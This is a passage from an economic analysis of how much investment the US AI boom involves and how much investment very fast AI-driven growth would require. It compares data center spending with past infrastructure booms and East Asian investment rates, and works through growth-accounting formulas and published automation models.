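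AI investment is also growing faster than many forecasters expected. In January 2026, *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) put data center spending at 0.5 percent of GDP and cited analysts' forecasts that it would reach 0.8 to 1.3 percent in five years. Epoch's figure for the same quarter was already above 1.3 percent, though Epoch uses a different method.

Some of the increase reflects higher prices. Carollo and colleagues found that demand from data centers has raised the price of memory chips and other inputs enough to increase overall US inflation. They expect that prices may rise further while demand exceeds production capacity. But chips and servers improve quickly, and Epoch notes that real investment in computers, which accounts for better quality, has grown faster than the dollar figures. The dollar figures are still the right ones to compare with the East Asian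 investment rates, which are also shares of GDP at each year's prices.

### Imported chips

Most of the equipment in American data centers comes from abroad. Furman assumes that 75 percent of the spending above trend goes to imports, with import shares of close to 90 percent for computers, 80 percent for communications equipment and 10 percent for construction. Many commentators subtract these imports from AI investment, which is appropriate only for some questions.

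GDP is the sum of consumption, investment, government purchases and exports, minus imports. Suppose that American companies buy $100 billion of servers, $90 billion of which are imported. Investment rises by $100 billion, but after imports are subtracted, GDP rises by only $10 billion, the part that Americans produced. Imports are subtracted because investment includes them even though they aren't American output, so importing the servers doesn't reduce GDP.

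The full $100 billion counts toward the investment rate. A server adds to the capital stock of the country that installs it, wherever it was made. South Korea and Singapore also bought much of their machinery abroad, and their investment rates include that machinery.

An estimate of how much the building boom has raised GDP so far has to subtract imports. Furman estimated the effect with FRB/US, a large model of the American economy that the Federal Reserve uses for forecasting. In the model, the boom had raised GDP by about 0.3 percent by the third quarter of 2026 and lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.1 percentage points. The effect on GDP was 0.6 percent when he included the rise in AI companies' share prices, which makes households richer and leads them to spend more. Neither figure includes productivity gains from using AI.

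Estimates of AI's contribution to growth can differ widely. In a March 2026 draft, Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, attributed essentially all US growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 to AI investment. Wachter and Wachter cite an estimate of about one-fifth for the year ending in that quarter. The choice of period explains some of the difference, and the treatment of imports can change such figures just as much.

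Subtracting imports may also remove too much. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States and has them made abroad. An imported chip's price includes payment for that design work, but US statistics miss most of the income Nvidia earns from it. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) estimates that official figures have therefore understated GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points, and that the gap could widen to 2 points by 2028. If Epoch is right, AI has already contributed more to actual growth than Furman calculated, though the amount of equipment installed is the same.

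### Chips that soon need replacing

Replacing old assets also counts as investment, and AI equipment becomes obsolete quickly. Alphabet spends about 65 percent of its technical investment on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years. Servers may well be replaced sooner if newer chips make old ones too expensive to run. The rest goes to data centers, whose parts last between seven and 40 years.

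Suppose a company spends $100 billion a year on chips that last four years. Its stock of chips grows to $400 billion by the end of the fourth year. In the fifth year, the company's spending only replaces the first $100 billion worth of chips, which go out of use, so the stock stops growing even though the company is investing as much as before.

Rapid growth in spending has hidden this effect so far. If chips last four years, the five firms have to replace in 2026 what they bought in 2022, when their entire capital spending was $155 billion. In 2030 they would have to replace the equipment they bought in 2026. If that equipment accounts for two-thirds of this year's spending, replacing it would cost more than $500 billion before their stock of chips could grow. Newer chips do more computing per dollar, so maintaining the same computing power would cost less. But a company that competes on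 the quality of its AI models can't keep its computing power constant while its rivals buy more.

Much of what the East Asian economies built, such as roads, housing and steel mills, lasted for decades. The same gross investment rate would add less to the American capital stock if a large part of it went into chips, which don't last as long.

### The $10 trillion projection and earlier booms

*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) gives the most detailed projection of American AI investment. It starts from the cost of one large data center campus. A campus that draws 200 megawatts of electricity, about as much as 170,000 homes, costs $8.2 billion. Of this, $2.2 billion is for the building, $0.4 billion for extra power infrastructure and $5.6 billion for computing equipment. Each gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) of capacity therefore costs about $41 billion.

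In the central case, companies complete 183 gigawatts of new American capacity between 2025 and 2032, which at that price costs $7.5 trillion. They also start another 118 gigawatts that they finish after 2032. Total investment over the eight years is $10.3 trillion, or an average of 3.63 percent of GDP a year. If the share of GDP was 1.2 percent in 2025 and 2.4 percent in 2026, as in Wachter and Wachter's table, it would have to average about 4.2 percent from 2027 to 2032.

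The projection depends on which announced projects companies actually build. EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* reports that the model assumes they never complete a further 227 gigawatts, more than two-fifths of all the capacity in the model. The estimate has also changed quickly. Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft estimated a total of $8.2 trillion, or 2.8 percent of GDP a year.

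The total seems to cover only new capacity, so keeping 183 gigawatts in service would cost extra. The computing equipment alone would be worth about $5.1 trillion at today's prices. Replacing it every six years would cost about $850 billion a year, and replacing it every four years would cost about $1.3 trillion a year. If GDP grows by 5 percent a year in dollar terms, those amounts would equal 1.9 and 2.8 percent of GDP in 2032.

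At 3.63 percent of GDP, AI investment would exceed investment in every major American infrastructure boom in Van Nieuwerburgh's comparison. The figures for railroads and telecoms come from the September version of the paper, and those for electrification and highways come from the March draft.

| Investment boom | Period | Average share of US GDP per year |
|---|---|---|
| Railroads | 1870–1890 | 2.24% |
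| Electrification | 1905–1925 | 1.1% |
| Interstate highways | 1956–1973 | 1.6% |
| Telecoms and fiber | 1996–2003 | 1.10% |
| AI, central case | 2025–2032 | 3.63% |

The comparison somewhat overstates AI investment relative to earlier booms. Van Nieuwerburgh has said that the historical figures were calculated on different bases and that the railroad figure may be too low because it excludes locomotives and rolling stock. The AI figure includes computers, which make up about two-thirds of the cost. Without them, the buildings and power infrastructure would average about 1.2 percent of GDP, roughly half the railroad figure. The AI figure is also a projection, while the others measure actual spending. Averages don't show peak spending, and telecom investment reached about 1.5 percent of GDP at its height, according to Wachter and Wachter.

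Aldasoro and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements compared booms by how much investment rose. They put the AI boom, including chip factories, at about 1 percent of GDP in mid-2025. That was similar to the American shale oil boom of the 2010s and half the rise in information technology investment during the dot-com boom. Japan's commercial property boom of the 1980s and Australia's mining boom were more than five times as large as the AI boom relative to GDP.

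AI investment has grown a lot since then, but the central case would still be smaller than the Japanese and Australian booms. Neither country's growth came close to 10 percent a year. Aldasoro and colleagues found little evidence that investment booms lead to faster growth in the five years after they end.

### Adding AI to the American investment rate

The AI boom's effect on total investment depends on what happens to other investment. The American economy has few idle workers. If data centers compete with other projects for electricians, equipment and loans, wages and interest rates rise, and some companies and households postpone building projects. Economists call this displacement, or crowding out.

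Furman's figures suggest that displacement may already be substantial. Private investment other than computers, communications equipment and data centers fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent in 2026. That 0.7-point drop is about half the size of the 1.3-point AI boom. Over the past year, construction spending, adjusted for costs, fell by 22 percent for factories and 13 percent each for offices and warehouses. AI probably did not cause all of these declines. For example, government subsidies had produced a surge in chip-factory construction that could not continue at the same pace. Half is therefore a reasonable assumption for partial displacement, but not a measured effect.

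The table adds Van Nieuwerburgh's 3.6 percent to the current American investment rate of 21.8 percent. It compares the results with Japan's average, the lowest of the five East Asian economies, and Singapore's, the highest.

| Assumption | US investment rate with AI | Below Japan's average (27.2%) | Below Singapore's average (34.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI displaces no other investment | 25.4% | 1.8 points | 9.0 points |
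| AI displaces half its own amount | 23.6% | 3.6 points | 10.8 points |

Even these totals are too high, because the 21.8 percent already includes some AI investment. If that AI investment was about 1 percent of GDP, the investment rate would be about 24.4 percent without displacement and 23.1 percent with it. The shortfall is much larger against East Asia's single-year peaks, which ranged from 37 to 46 percent of GDP. Even on the most generous assumption in the table, the United States would be more than 11 percentage points below the lowest of those peaks.

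Matching Japan's average would mean investing an additional 5.4 percent of GDP, or about $1.8 trillion a year in today's economy. Matching China's average of 34 percent would take about $4.1 trillion a year, more than five times what the five largest builders are spending worldwide in 2026. If half of any new AI investment displaced other investment, both amounts would double.

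## Working out the investment that a given growth rate requires

Matching Japan's average investment rate would cost the United States an additional $1.8 trillion a year. But Japan grew by about 10 percent a year, and some projections of growth from AI are 15 or 30 percent. No large economy has sustained such rates, so the investment they would require has to be calculated. The calculation starts from the rule that a country's capital stock grows by what the country invests and shrinks by what wears out.

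### From capital growth to an investment rate

The small economy in the first section has a GDP of $100 billion, a capital stock of $300 billion and a depreciation rate of 5 percent. Suppose its output grows by 10 percent a year and it keeps using $3 of capital for each dollar of output. Its capital must also grow by 10 percent, or $30 billion. It must also replace the $15 billion of capital that wears out, so it must invest $45 billion in total, or 45 percent of its GDP.

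The same steps work for any numbers. If capital grows at the rate g and depreciates at the rate d, investment equals (g + d) times the capital stock. Dividing by GDP turns investment into the investment rate s and the capital stock into the capital-output ratio v:

required investment rate = capital-output ratio × (growth rate + depreciation rate)

s = v(g + d)

Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar built some of the earliest growth models on this relationship in the 1930s and 1940s. Krusell and Smith show in *Is Piketty's "Second Law of Capitalism" Fundamental?* (2014) that it is still part of the textbook model. The table uses a capital-output ratio of 3.5 and a depreciation rate of 5 percent, the values Korinek and colleagues chose for the United States.

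| Growth per year | To replace old capital | To add new capital | Required investment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 17.5% of GDP | 7% of GDP | 24.5% of GDP |
| 5% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 35% |
| 10% | 17.5% | 35% | 52.5% |
| 15% | 17.5% | 52.5% | 70% |
| 23.6% | 17.5% | 82.5% | 100% |
| 30% | 17.5% | 105% | 122.5% |

Each additional percentage point of growth requires investment of another 3.5 percent of GDP. At 15 percent growth, 30 percent of GDP would remain for everything other than investment, including food, health care and defense. At 23.6 percent, nothing would remain, so this is the highest growth rate the economy could sustain out of its own output with these values. Growth of 30 percent would require it to invest more than it produces.

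Some versions of the formula leave out depreciation. In Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, for example, the capital-output ratio is s/g. Krusell and Smith explain that this is consistent with the textbook version because Piketty subtracts depreciation from both saving and income. But the investment rates of East Asia and the United States are gross figures, which include replacement. For comparison with those rates, Piketty's version would give a requirement of 52.5 percent of GDP for 15 percent growth, which is 17.5 points too low.

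The formula is also pure accounting. Ray (2024), in *Piketty's Laws*, calls it "not a theory" until somebody takes a position on at least one of its variables. It gives the investment that keeps capital growing as fast as output, but investing 70 percent of GDP would not necessarily make an economy grow by 15 percent. In the first section's growth equation, with a capital share of 35 percent and a workforce growing by 0.7 percent, capital growth of 15 percent contributes 5.3 points and labor 0.5 points. TFP, which grew by about 3 percent a year in China, would have to contribute the other 9 points or so.

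### How much the inputs matter

American fixed assets were worth $91.5 trillion at the end of 2024, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets* (2025). GDP that year was about $29 trillion, so the official capital-output ratio is about 3.1, somewhat below 3.5. Estimates of depreciation also differ. Marginal Revolution's *Depreciating Capital* (2014) cites a rate of 4.1 percent from the researchers who built the Penn World Table's capital estimates, but itself uses 3.75 percent, with a capital-output ratio of 4.

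| Capital-output ratio | Depreciation rate | Required at 2% growth | At 10% | At 15% | At 30% | Highest possible growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 5% | 24.5% | 52.5% | 70% | 122.5% | 23.6% |
| 3.1 | 5% | 21.7% | 46.5% | 62% | 108.5% | 27.3% |
| 3.5 | 4.1% | 21.4% | 49.4% | 66.9% | 119.4% | 24.5% |
| 4 | 3.75% | 23% | 55% | 75% | 135% | 21.3% |

With the official capital stock and 5 percent depreciation, the formula gives 21.7 percent of GDP at today's growth rate, almost exactly what the United States invests. The second row therefore probably describes the current economy best. It lowers the investment required for 15 percent growth by eight points, to 62 percent of GDP, which is still far more than any of the East Asian economies invested in any year. Growth of 30 percent requires more than all of GDP in every row.

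### The capital-output ratio that a projection implies

Rearranging the formula as v = s/(g + d) gives the capital-output ratio at which an investment rate that seems achievable would support a projected growth rate. The table again assumes 5 percent depreciation. Its investment rates are roughly the current American rate, China's average from 1978 to 2014, and the level China and Singapore reached in their peak years.

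| Growth per year | Investing 22% of GDP | Investing 34% | Investing 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| 15% | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 30% | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

Someone who projects 30 percent growth and thinks the country could invest 45 percent of its GDP is therefore assuming a capital-output ratio of about 1.3. Each dollar of buildings, machines and software would have to produce well over twice as much per year as it does now.

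Some economies have grown fast with ratios well below the American one. Japan grew by 10.2 percent a year while investing 27.2 percent of GDP, which implies a ratio of about 1.8. Singapore's figures imply about 2.5, and those of South Korea, Taiwan and China fall in between. These are upper estimates, because the calculation assumes that capital grew only as fast as output, and in several of these countries it grew faster. With the American ratio, all five would have needed to invest 43 percent of GDP or more to grow as fast as they did. They managed it while investing about 30 percent partly because they started with so little capital.

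Technology also doesn't fix the capital-output ratio. In the textbook model that Krusell and Smith describe, people save a constant share of GDP, and the ratio settles at a lower level when growth is faster. With their example values, a saving rate of 26 percent and depreciation of 5 percent, the ratio would be 3.3 at 3 percent growth and 1.3 at 15 percent. Fast technological progress in this model therefore makes capital scarce relative to output, but doesn't require investing a larger share of GDP.

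But scarce capital is profitable. If its owners receive 35 percent of income, a capital-output ratio of 3.5 gives them a gross return of 10 percent a year, and a ratio of 1.3 gives them 27 percent. Investors would then have a strong reason to build more, so the ratio would probably not fall that far. The required investment therefore depends on how much investment higher returns attract and on how far technology reduces the need for capital, which the next section covers.

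### When part of the capital is computers

A single depreciation rate hides large differences between assets. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* calculates from official figures for 2024 that American business structures lost 2.8 percent of their value in a year, equipment 13.7 percent, and intellectual property (software, research and artistic works) 24.4 percent. Computers lose value even faster. Statistics Canada depreciates them at 47 percent a year, compared with 13 percent for motors, generators and transformers.

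Assets that lose value quickly make up a much larger share of a country's investment than of its capital stock. Intellectual property made up 15.1 percent of American business capital in 2024 but 40.5 percent of new business investment, according to Poleg. Businesses invested $29.60 in intellectual property that year for every $100 of it they held, compared with $4.20 for every $100 of structures.

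To allow for this, we apply the formula to each type of capital and add up the results:

s = v₁(g + d₁) + v₂(g + d₂) + …

Suppose the total capital-output ratio stays at 3.5, but some of the capital is computers that lose 47 percent of their value a year, while the rest loses 5 percent.

| Computers, as a share of one year's GDP | Required at 2% growth | Required at 15% growth | Highest possible growth |
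|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 70% | 23.6% |
| 10% | 28.7% | 74.2% | 22.4% |
| 50% | 45.5% | 91% | 17.6% |

The 10 percent row is close to Van Nieuwerburgh's projection of the AI buildout, in which the computing equipment would cost about a tenth of a year's GDP in 2032. At that scale, short-lived equipment adds only about four points to the required investment. It would add 21 points if computers came to be worth half a year's GDP, as they might in an economy where AI does most of the work.

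The 47 percent depreciation rate may be too high for AI equipment. Alphabet expects to use its servers for six years, which implies that they lose roughly a third of their remaining value each year. At that rate, the investment required for 15 percent growth in the bottom row falls from 91 to 84 percent. The calculation also leaves out the falling price of computing.

### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

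The formula takes a growth rate as given, whereas an economic model can show how AI would produce the growth and how much capital the economy would use. Korinek and colleagues published such a model in September 2026 through the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to Anthropic. It covers the United States up to the start of 2030.

Output in the model comes from a very large number of tasks, each done either by people or by capital. AI affects only cognitive work (such as management, professional, sales and office jobs), which 62 percent of workers do. The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics. Each scenario consists mainly of five assumptions about AI, and the table gives their values for 2030.

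| Assumption for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work actually done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where AI is used | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of the economy's tasks done with AI: 4, 12 or 30 percent. The rise in TFP is roughly that share times the natural logarithm of one plus the productivity gain, times labor's 60 percent share of income. In the substantial scenario the logarithm is 0.45, so TFP rises by 0.12 × 0.45 × 0.60, or about 3 percent. People still do the remaining tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is only 0.5, so those tasks limit how much output rises.

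Automation also moves work from people to capital. Companies then want more computers, buildings and other equipment, which raises the return to owners of capital. Korinek and colleagues assume an elasticity of capital supply of 3, meaning that for every 1 percent by which AI raises the return before depreciation, the capital stock is 3 percent larger than it would have been. Without AI, capital earns 11.5 percent of its value a year before depreciation and 6.5 percent after it. If AI raised the return after depreciation to 7.5 percent, the capital stock would be about 26 percent larger.

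| Result at the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| Capital stock, compared with no AI | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| Net return to capital | 6.6% | 7.0% | 8.3% |

The growth rates are logarithmic, so the 15.4 percent is equivalent to an ordinary rate of 16.6 percent. TFP rises far less than GDP in every scenario. According to the growth equation, the additional capital accounts for about two-thirds of the GDP gain in the substantial scenario and about three-quarters in the extreme one. So most of the extra output depends on building that capital within three and a half years.

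Korinek and colleagues describe the scenarios as illustrations and give them no probabilities. Some of the economists who reviewed the model thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, according to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a web page that lets readers try their own assumptions.

### The investment behind the scenarios

The paper contains no investment rates. The model has no saving decisions, and because some of the capital may be financed from abroad, Korinek and colleagues saw no need to divide output between consumption and investment. But investment over a period must equal the growth of the capital stock plus depreciation, so the published results are enough for an estimate. The investment rates below are new arithmetic based on the paper, not results that its authors endorse. They rest on these assumptions:

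- Without AI, GDP and capital both grow by 2 percent a year and the capital-output ratio is 3.48, which the paper rounds to 3.5.
- In mid-2026, AI has already raised the capital stock by 0.8 percent in the modest scenario, 1.6 percent in the substantial one and 2.4 percent in the extreme one. These figures come from putting the paper's starting values into its equations.
- At the start of 2030, capital and GDP have the published values.
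- Between those dates, capital and GDP follow the paper's adoption curves, with an approximate reduction for unemployment.
- All capital depreciates by 5 percent a year, and its price relative to other goods doesn't change.

The table's dollar amounts are calculated from the 2030 GDP figures on Anthropic's page, which are at 2025 prices. Each amount is in trillions and covers the whole period from mid-2026 to the start of 2030.

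| Scenario | Growth of the capital stock | Depreciation | Total investment | Total GDP | Investment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 10 | 20 | 30 | 114 | 26% |
| Substantial | 22 | 21 | 43 | 117 | 37% |
| Extreme | 71 | 24 | 95 | 126 | 75% |

The same method gives an investment rate of 24 percent for an economy without AI. By comparison, the substantial scenario requires about $16 trillion more investment, and the extreme scenario about $67 trillion more. Van Nieuwerburgh's central projection for AI investment is $10.3 trillion over eight years.

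The substantial scenario has growth of only 5.4 percent in its final year, but its investment rate of 37 percent is higher than the long-run average of any of the five East Asian economies. Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI will be able to do and how widely people will use it, then ran the answers through the model. The median result was growth of 5.3 percent and a capital stock 13.5 percent above the path without AI, almost the same as in the substantial scenario.

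Investment would start below these averages and rise steeply, because AI spreads slowly at first. In 2029, it would be about 44 percent of GDP in the substantial scenario and roughly 105 percent in the extreme one. These figures are less certain than the averages, since the paper doesn't give the capital stock at the start of 2029. For the extreme scenario, anything from 100 to 110 percent is plausible.

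With a constant capital-output ratio, the formula gives required investment of only about 70 percent of GDP for 15 percent growth. The extreme scenario needs more because capital must grow faster than output. As machines and computers take over tasks from people, the capital-output ratio rises from 3.5 to 4.1, and the capital stock grows by more than 20 percent in the final year. Automation in this model makes growth more dependent on investment, at least until 2030.

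Changing the path between the two dates makes little difference. If capital and GDP each grew at a constant rate throughout, the extreme scenario's average would be 73 percent instead of 75. The initial capital stock matters more. With the official capital-output ratio of 3.1, the averages would fall to about 33 percent in the substantial scenario and 67 percent in the extreme one. Faster depreciation of AI equipment would raise them again.

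### If capital is harder or easier to obtain

The elasticity of capital supply is one of the least certain numbers in the model. Korinek and colleagues took it from research by Moll and two coauthors on how much wealth households hold in the long run at different returns, and halved their estimate to 3. They acknowledge that this is still higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. They argue that much of the new capital would be computing equipment, which companies can finance on world markets and install in a year or two. This is reasonable for data centers, but the model has only one kind of capital and doesn't show how much of the increase would be computers.

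They also ran the two larger scenarios with other elasticities. The investment rates in this table come from the same new calculation as before.

| Elasticity of capital supply | Substantial: GDP gain | Substantial: capital gain | Substantial: investment rate | Extreme: GDP gain | Extreme: capital gain | Extreme: investment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4% | 9.3% | 33% | 21.3% | 33.5% | 55% |
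| 3 | 8.3% | 13.8% | 37% | 32.4% | 56.3% | 75% |
| 6 | 9.1% | 15.7% | 38% | 37.2% | 67.1% | 84% |
| Unlimited | 10.0% | 18.2% | 41% | 43.3% | 82.2% | 97% |

If capital is hard to obtain, growth is slower but doesn't disappear. With an elasticity of 1, the extreme scenario still raises GDP by 21.3 percent, but even this requires investment equal to 55 percent of GDP. The average wage ends up 9.2 percent below its level without AI, compared with 9.7 percent above it in the main version, because owners of scarce capital receive more of the gains.

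The model may understate how high returns would go. People who expect to be much richer in a few years have less reason to save now, so they may demand a higher return on their savings. Korinek and colleagues say that including this effect could raise the return to capital substantially, and they plan to add it.

### Foreign finance and temporary growth

A country can invest more than it saves if foreigners lend it money or buy its assets. It then imports more than it exports, so it can invest while giving up less consumption. The required investment rate stays the same, but a rate above 100 percent of GDP becomes possible.

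The amounts would be very large, however. Even if Americans consumed only as much as they would have without AI, foreigners would have to provide about 10 percent of US GDP a year on average in the substantial scenario and about 43 percent in the extreme one. Foreign finance also can't help to meet Davidson's definition of explosive growth, which refers to gross world product, because the world as a whole has nobody to borrow from.

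Output can also grow faster than capital for a while. Companies might run their factories for longer hours, or use AI to get more out of equipment they already own. Suppose an economy starts with a capital-output ratio of 3.5 and keeps investing 24.5 percent of GDP, the amount that normally supports 2 percent growth, while its output grows by 15 percent a year. The first year's growth is consistent with the formula because the capital-output ratio falls to 3.1. The ratio would be 2.1 after five years and 1.6 after ten, and would eventually approach 1.2.

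This makes a single year of 15 percent growth, such as the one that would decide the August 2026 bet, much less demanding of investment than a decade of it. But capital would grow by only 2 percent in that first year, so TFP would have to rise by almost 14 percent. To sustain that growth, the economy would need a technology that made its existing buildings and machines far more productive every year.

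## How automation could raise the growth obtained from each unit of investment

Singapore's growth slowed even as its investment rose, partly because each new machine had fewer new workers to run it. AI that could do people's work would remove that limit, because a country could build more workers as well as more machines, and investment alone could then sustain growth. The investment needed would depend mostly on the cost of building a machine that replaces a worker and on whether AI research keeps making capital more productive.

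### Capital that needs no workers

Suppose the small economy from the first section doubles its $300 billion capital stock without adding workers or improving its technology. With a capital share of 35 percent, its annual output rises only from $100 billion to $127 billion. If it invests 25 percent of GDP, it spends $32 billion a year on new capital, but depreciation is now $30 billion a year. Almost all of the investment therefore replaces worn-out capital, and growth nearly stops.

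In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the theory, Trammell and Korinek (2023) attribute this to capital and labor being poor substitutes for each other. The elasticity of substitution between them is one or less, so the scarcer input limits output. Rich countries have kept growing because technology has made each worker about 2 percent more productive every year.

Now suppose that machines can do all the work. Doubling the machines then doubles output, and output Y is proportional to the capital stock K:

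Y = A × K

A is the output from each dollar of capital, or one divided by the capital-output ratio. If machines make more machines, it is also "how many machines a machine can build per year", as Trammell and Korinek put it. With an investment rate s and a depreciation rate d, the economy grows at this rate:

growth rate = s × A − d

The small economy has an A of one-third, so investing 25 percent of GDP makes it grow 3.3 percent a year. Its capital grew at the same rate in the first section, but now output grows as fast as capital, and growth never slows.

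This is the previous section's formula rearranged, so growth of 15 percent a year with a capital-output ratio of 3.5 still requires investing 70 percent of GDP. But TFP would not have to grow at all if the work were automated, whereas with human workers it would also have to grow by about 9 percent a year.

For growth to last forever, output has to stay exactly proportional to capital. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) calls this a knife-edge condition, because diminishing returns eventually set in if output grows even slightly slower than capital. Land and minerals will always be limited, so the condition probably won't hold exactly. But Trammell and Korinek put the share of income going to natural resources below 5 percent. Even at 5 percent, capital could grow a hundredfold while output per dollar of capital fell by only a fifth.

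In that case, they calculate, full automation would eventually make growth 20 times as fast as technological progress, compared with 1.5 times today. At the recent American TFP growth rate of 0.68 percent, growth would be nearly 14 percent a year. But if the United States kept investing 22 percent of GDP and started with a capital-output ratio of 3.5, growth would begin at about 2 percent and reach only about 6 percent after a century.

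### How much a fully automated economy would save

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models how an economy reaches full automation and how much people then save. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do every task people can. In the model, output comes from many small tasks of differing complexity, and machines become able to do increasingly complex ones.

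Labor can stop being scarce before machines can do everything. Suppose machines supply 90 percent of the economy's total capacity for work and people supply the rest. Once machines can do more than 90 percent of tasks, the remaining tasks are too few to occupy everyone, so some people work on the same tasks as machines. A worker then earns no more than a machine.

The benefit of automation depends on how much capital the economy has relative to labor. Full automation makes output twice what people could produce alone if there is as much capital as labor, and eleven times what they could produce if there is ten times as much. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation.

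Once automation is complete, growth and saving settle at constant rates:

growth rate = (A − r − d) / h

saving rate = (growth rate + d) / A

Here r is the rate at which people discount the future, and h is their aversion to uneven consumption over time. A − d is what capital earns after depreciation. The more that return exceeds r, the faster people accumulate capital. Saving makes consumption low now and high later, so people with a high h save less. The table uses an r of 2 percent and a d of 5 percent. Growth rates are logarithmic.

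| Capital-output ratio | Aversion to uneven consumption (h) | Growth per year | Saving rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 1 | 22% | 93% |
| 3.5 | 2 | 11% | 55% |
| 1 | 1 | 93% | 98% |
| 1 | 2 | 47% | 52% |

With the American capital-output ratio of 3.5, even the lower saving rate is nine percentage points above Singapore's highest investment rate in any year. Investment rates would therefore still be very high with full automation alone. If capital becomes three and a half times as productive (bottom rows), people in the model mostly use the gain for faster growth, and still save about half their income or more.

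But nobody in this debate projects growth of 47 percent, and a country with capital this productive could choose to grow more slowly. To grow 15 percent, it would need to invest only 20 percent of GDP, slightly less than the United States invests now.

Today's capital-output ratio is a poor guide to what A would be after full automation, because people now help produce the output. An automated economy would have to build replacements for them, and if those were expensive, A could be lower than it is today.

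### What an AI worker costs

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) calculate how cheap an AI worker would have to be. In their model, AI and human workers are interchangeable, and technology doesn't improve. Investment pays either for AI workers, which cost c dollars each, or for other capital. Growth is fastest when 70 percent of investment goes into AI workers, because labor has a weight of 0.7 in production.

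They put 2019 figures for the United States into the model: GDP of $20 trillion, capital of $70 trillion and 180 million workers. If depreciation is small enough to ignore, long-run growth is

growth rate = 1,262 × s / c^0.7

Growth therefore reaches 30 percent a year if

c ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

To estimate c, Erdil and Besiroglu assumed that AI software could match the efficiency of the human brain, which by one estimate performs about 10^15 operations a second. Computing at that rate cost about $15,000 a year at 2023 prices. The required investment rate is then 20 percent of GDP, or 40 percent if capital depreciates by about 30 percent a year.

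The table applies their formula to other costs. The capital-output ratio counts AI workers as capital.

| Cost of an AI worker | Capital-output ratio | Investment needed for 30% growth | With 30% depreciation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | 0.13 | 4% of GDP | 8% of GDP |
| $15,000 | 0.7 | 20% | 40% |
| $45,000 | 1.4 | 43% | 86% |
| $150,000 | 3.3 | 100% | 200% |

If each AI worker costs $150,000, the capital-output ratio is close to that of the United States, and 30 percent growth would require investing all of GDP. So in this model, automation lowers the investment requirement only if AI workers are cheap. Even at $15,000 each, spending on AI workers would take 14 percent of GDP a year, about nine times what the United States now invests in AI.

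The $15,000 figure is probably too low for 2023. Erdil and Besiroglu assumed that a chip costs $30,000, uses $30,000 of electricity and lasts three years, and they spread the total over those years. So $15,000 pays for only one year of an AI worker's time. The growth formula should use the full cost of adding a worker to the stock, which would be about $45,000 for three years of computing and electricity. That raises the required investment from 20 to 43 percent of GDP, not counting the cost of replacing worn-out chips.

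Cheaper computing may since have made up for much of this. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that hardware prices halve about every 2.5 years. At that pace, $45,000 would fall to about $20,000 in three years, and the formula gives 24 percent of GDP for the lower figure. Each further halving would raise growth by about 60 percent at the same investment rate. However, heavy demand for chips could slow the decline, and the calculation assumes constant prices.

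The estimate of the brain's computing power matters even more. The high end of the cited range is ten times the central figure, which would raise the cost from $15,000 to $150,000. But better software could do the same work with far fewer operations, and developers can copy the best AI system as often as they like.

The $15,000 also doesn't include a robot body. Industrial robots for jobs such as spot welding cost about $100,000. If every AI worker needed one, the total cost per worker would be $115,000 and the required investment would be 83 percent of GDP. Erdil and Besiroglu expect robots to become cheaper as production expands, and many AI workers would do office jobs that need no robot. But their model assumes that AI can replace human labor in general, so the average cost per AI worker has to include the robots needed for physical work.

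### Research that makes capital more productive

That calculation holds technology (A) fixed. If A rises, the same investment rate gives faster growth every year, because the capital stock expands and each dollar of capital also produces more.

growth rate = growth of A + (s × A) − d

Suppose a fully automated economy invests 30 percent of GDP, roughly the East Asian average, and starts with a capital-output ratio of 3.5. If productivity (A) rises by 5 percent a year, output growth is 8.6 percent at first, 14 percent after ten years and 23 percent after twenty. It reaches 30 percent after about 26 years, without any increase in the investment rate. If A rises by only 3.05 percent a year, China's average rate of TFP growth, reaching 30 percent takes about 44 years. At the American rate of 0.68 percent, it takes about 200.

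AI could raise A faster by doing research. Trammell and Korinek estimate that Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if AI software matched the brain in ability and efficiency. That is about the number of people doing research worldwide. The computing power of these chips has doubled about every ten months for six years. More output pays for more chips and therefore more research, which raises output again.

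The main obstacle to this feedback is that ideas get harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and three coauthors found in 2020 that American research productivity halves every 13 years, so research effort has to double in that time just to keep growth per person constant. Computing power has grown far faster than that, so automated research could still speed up growth for a while.

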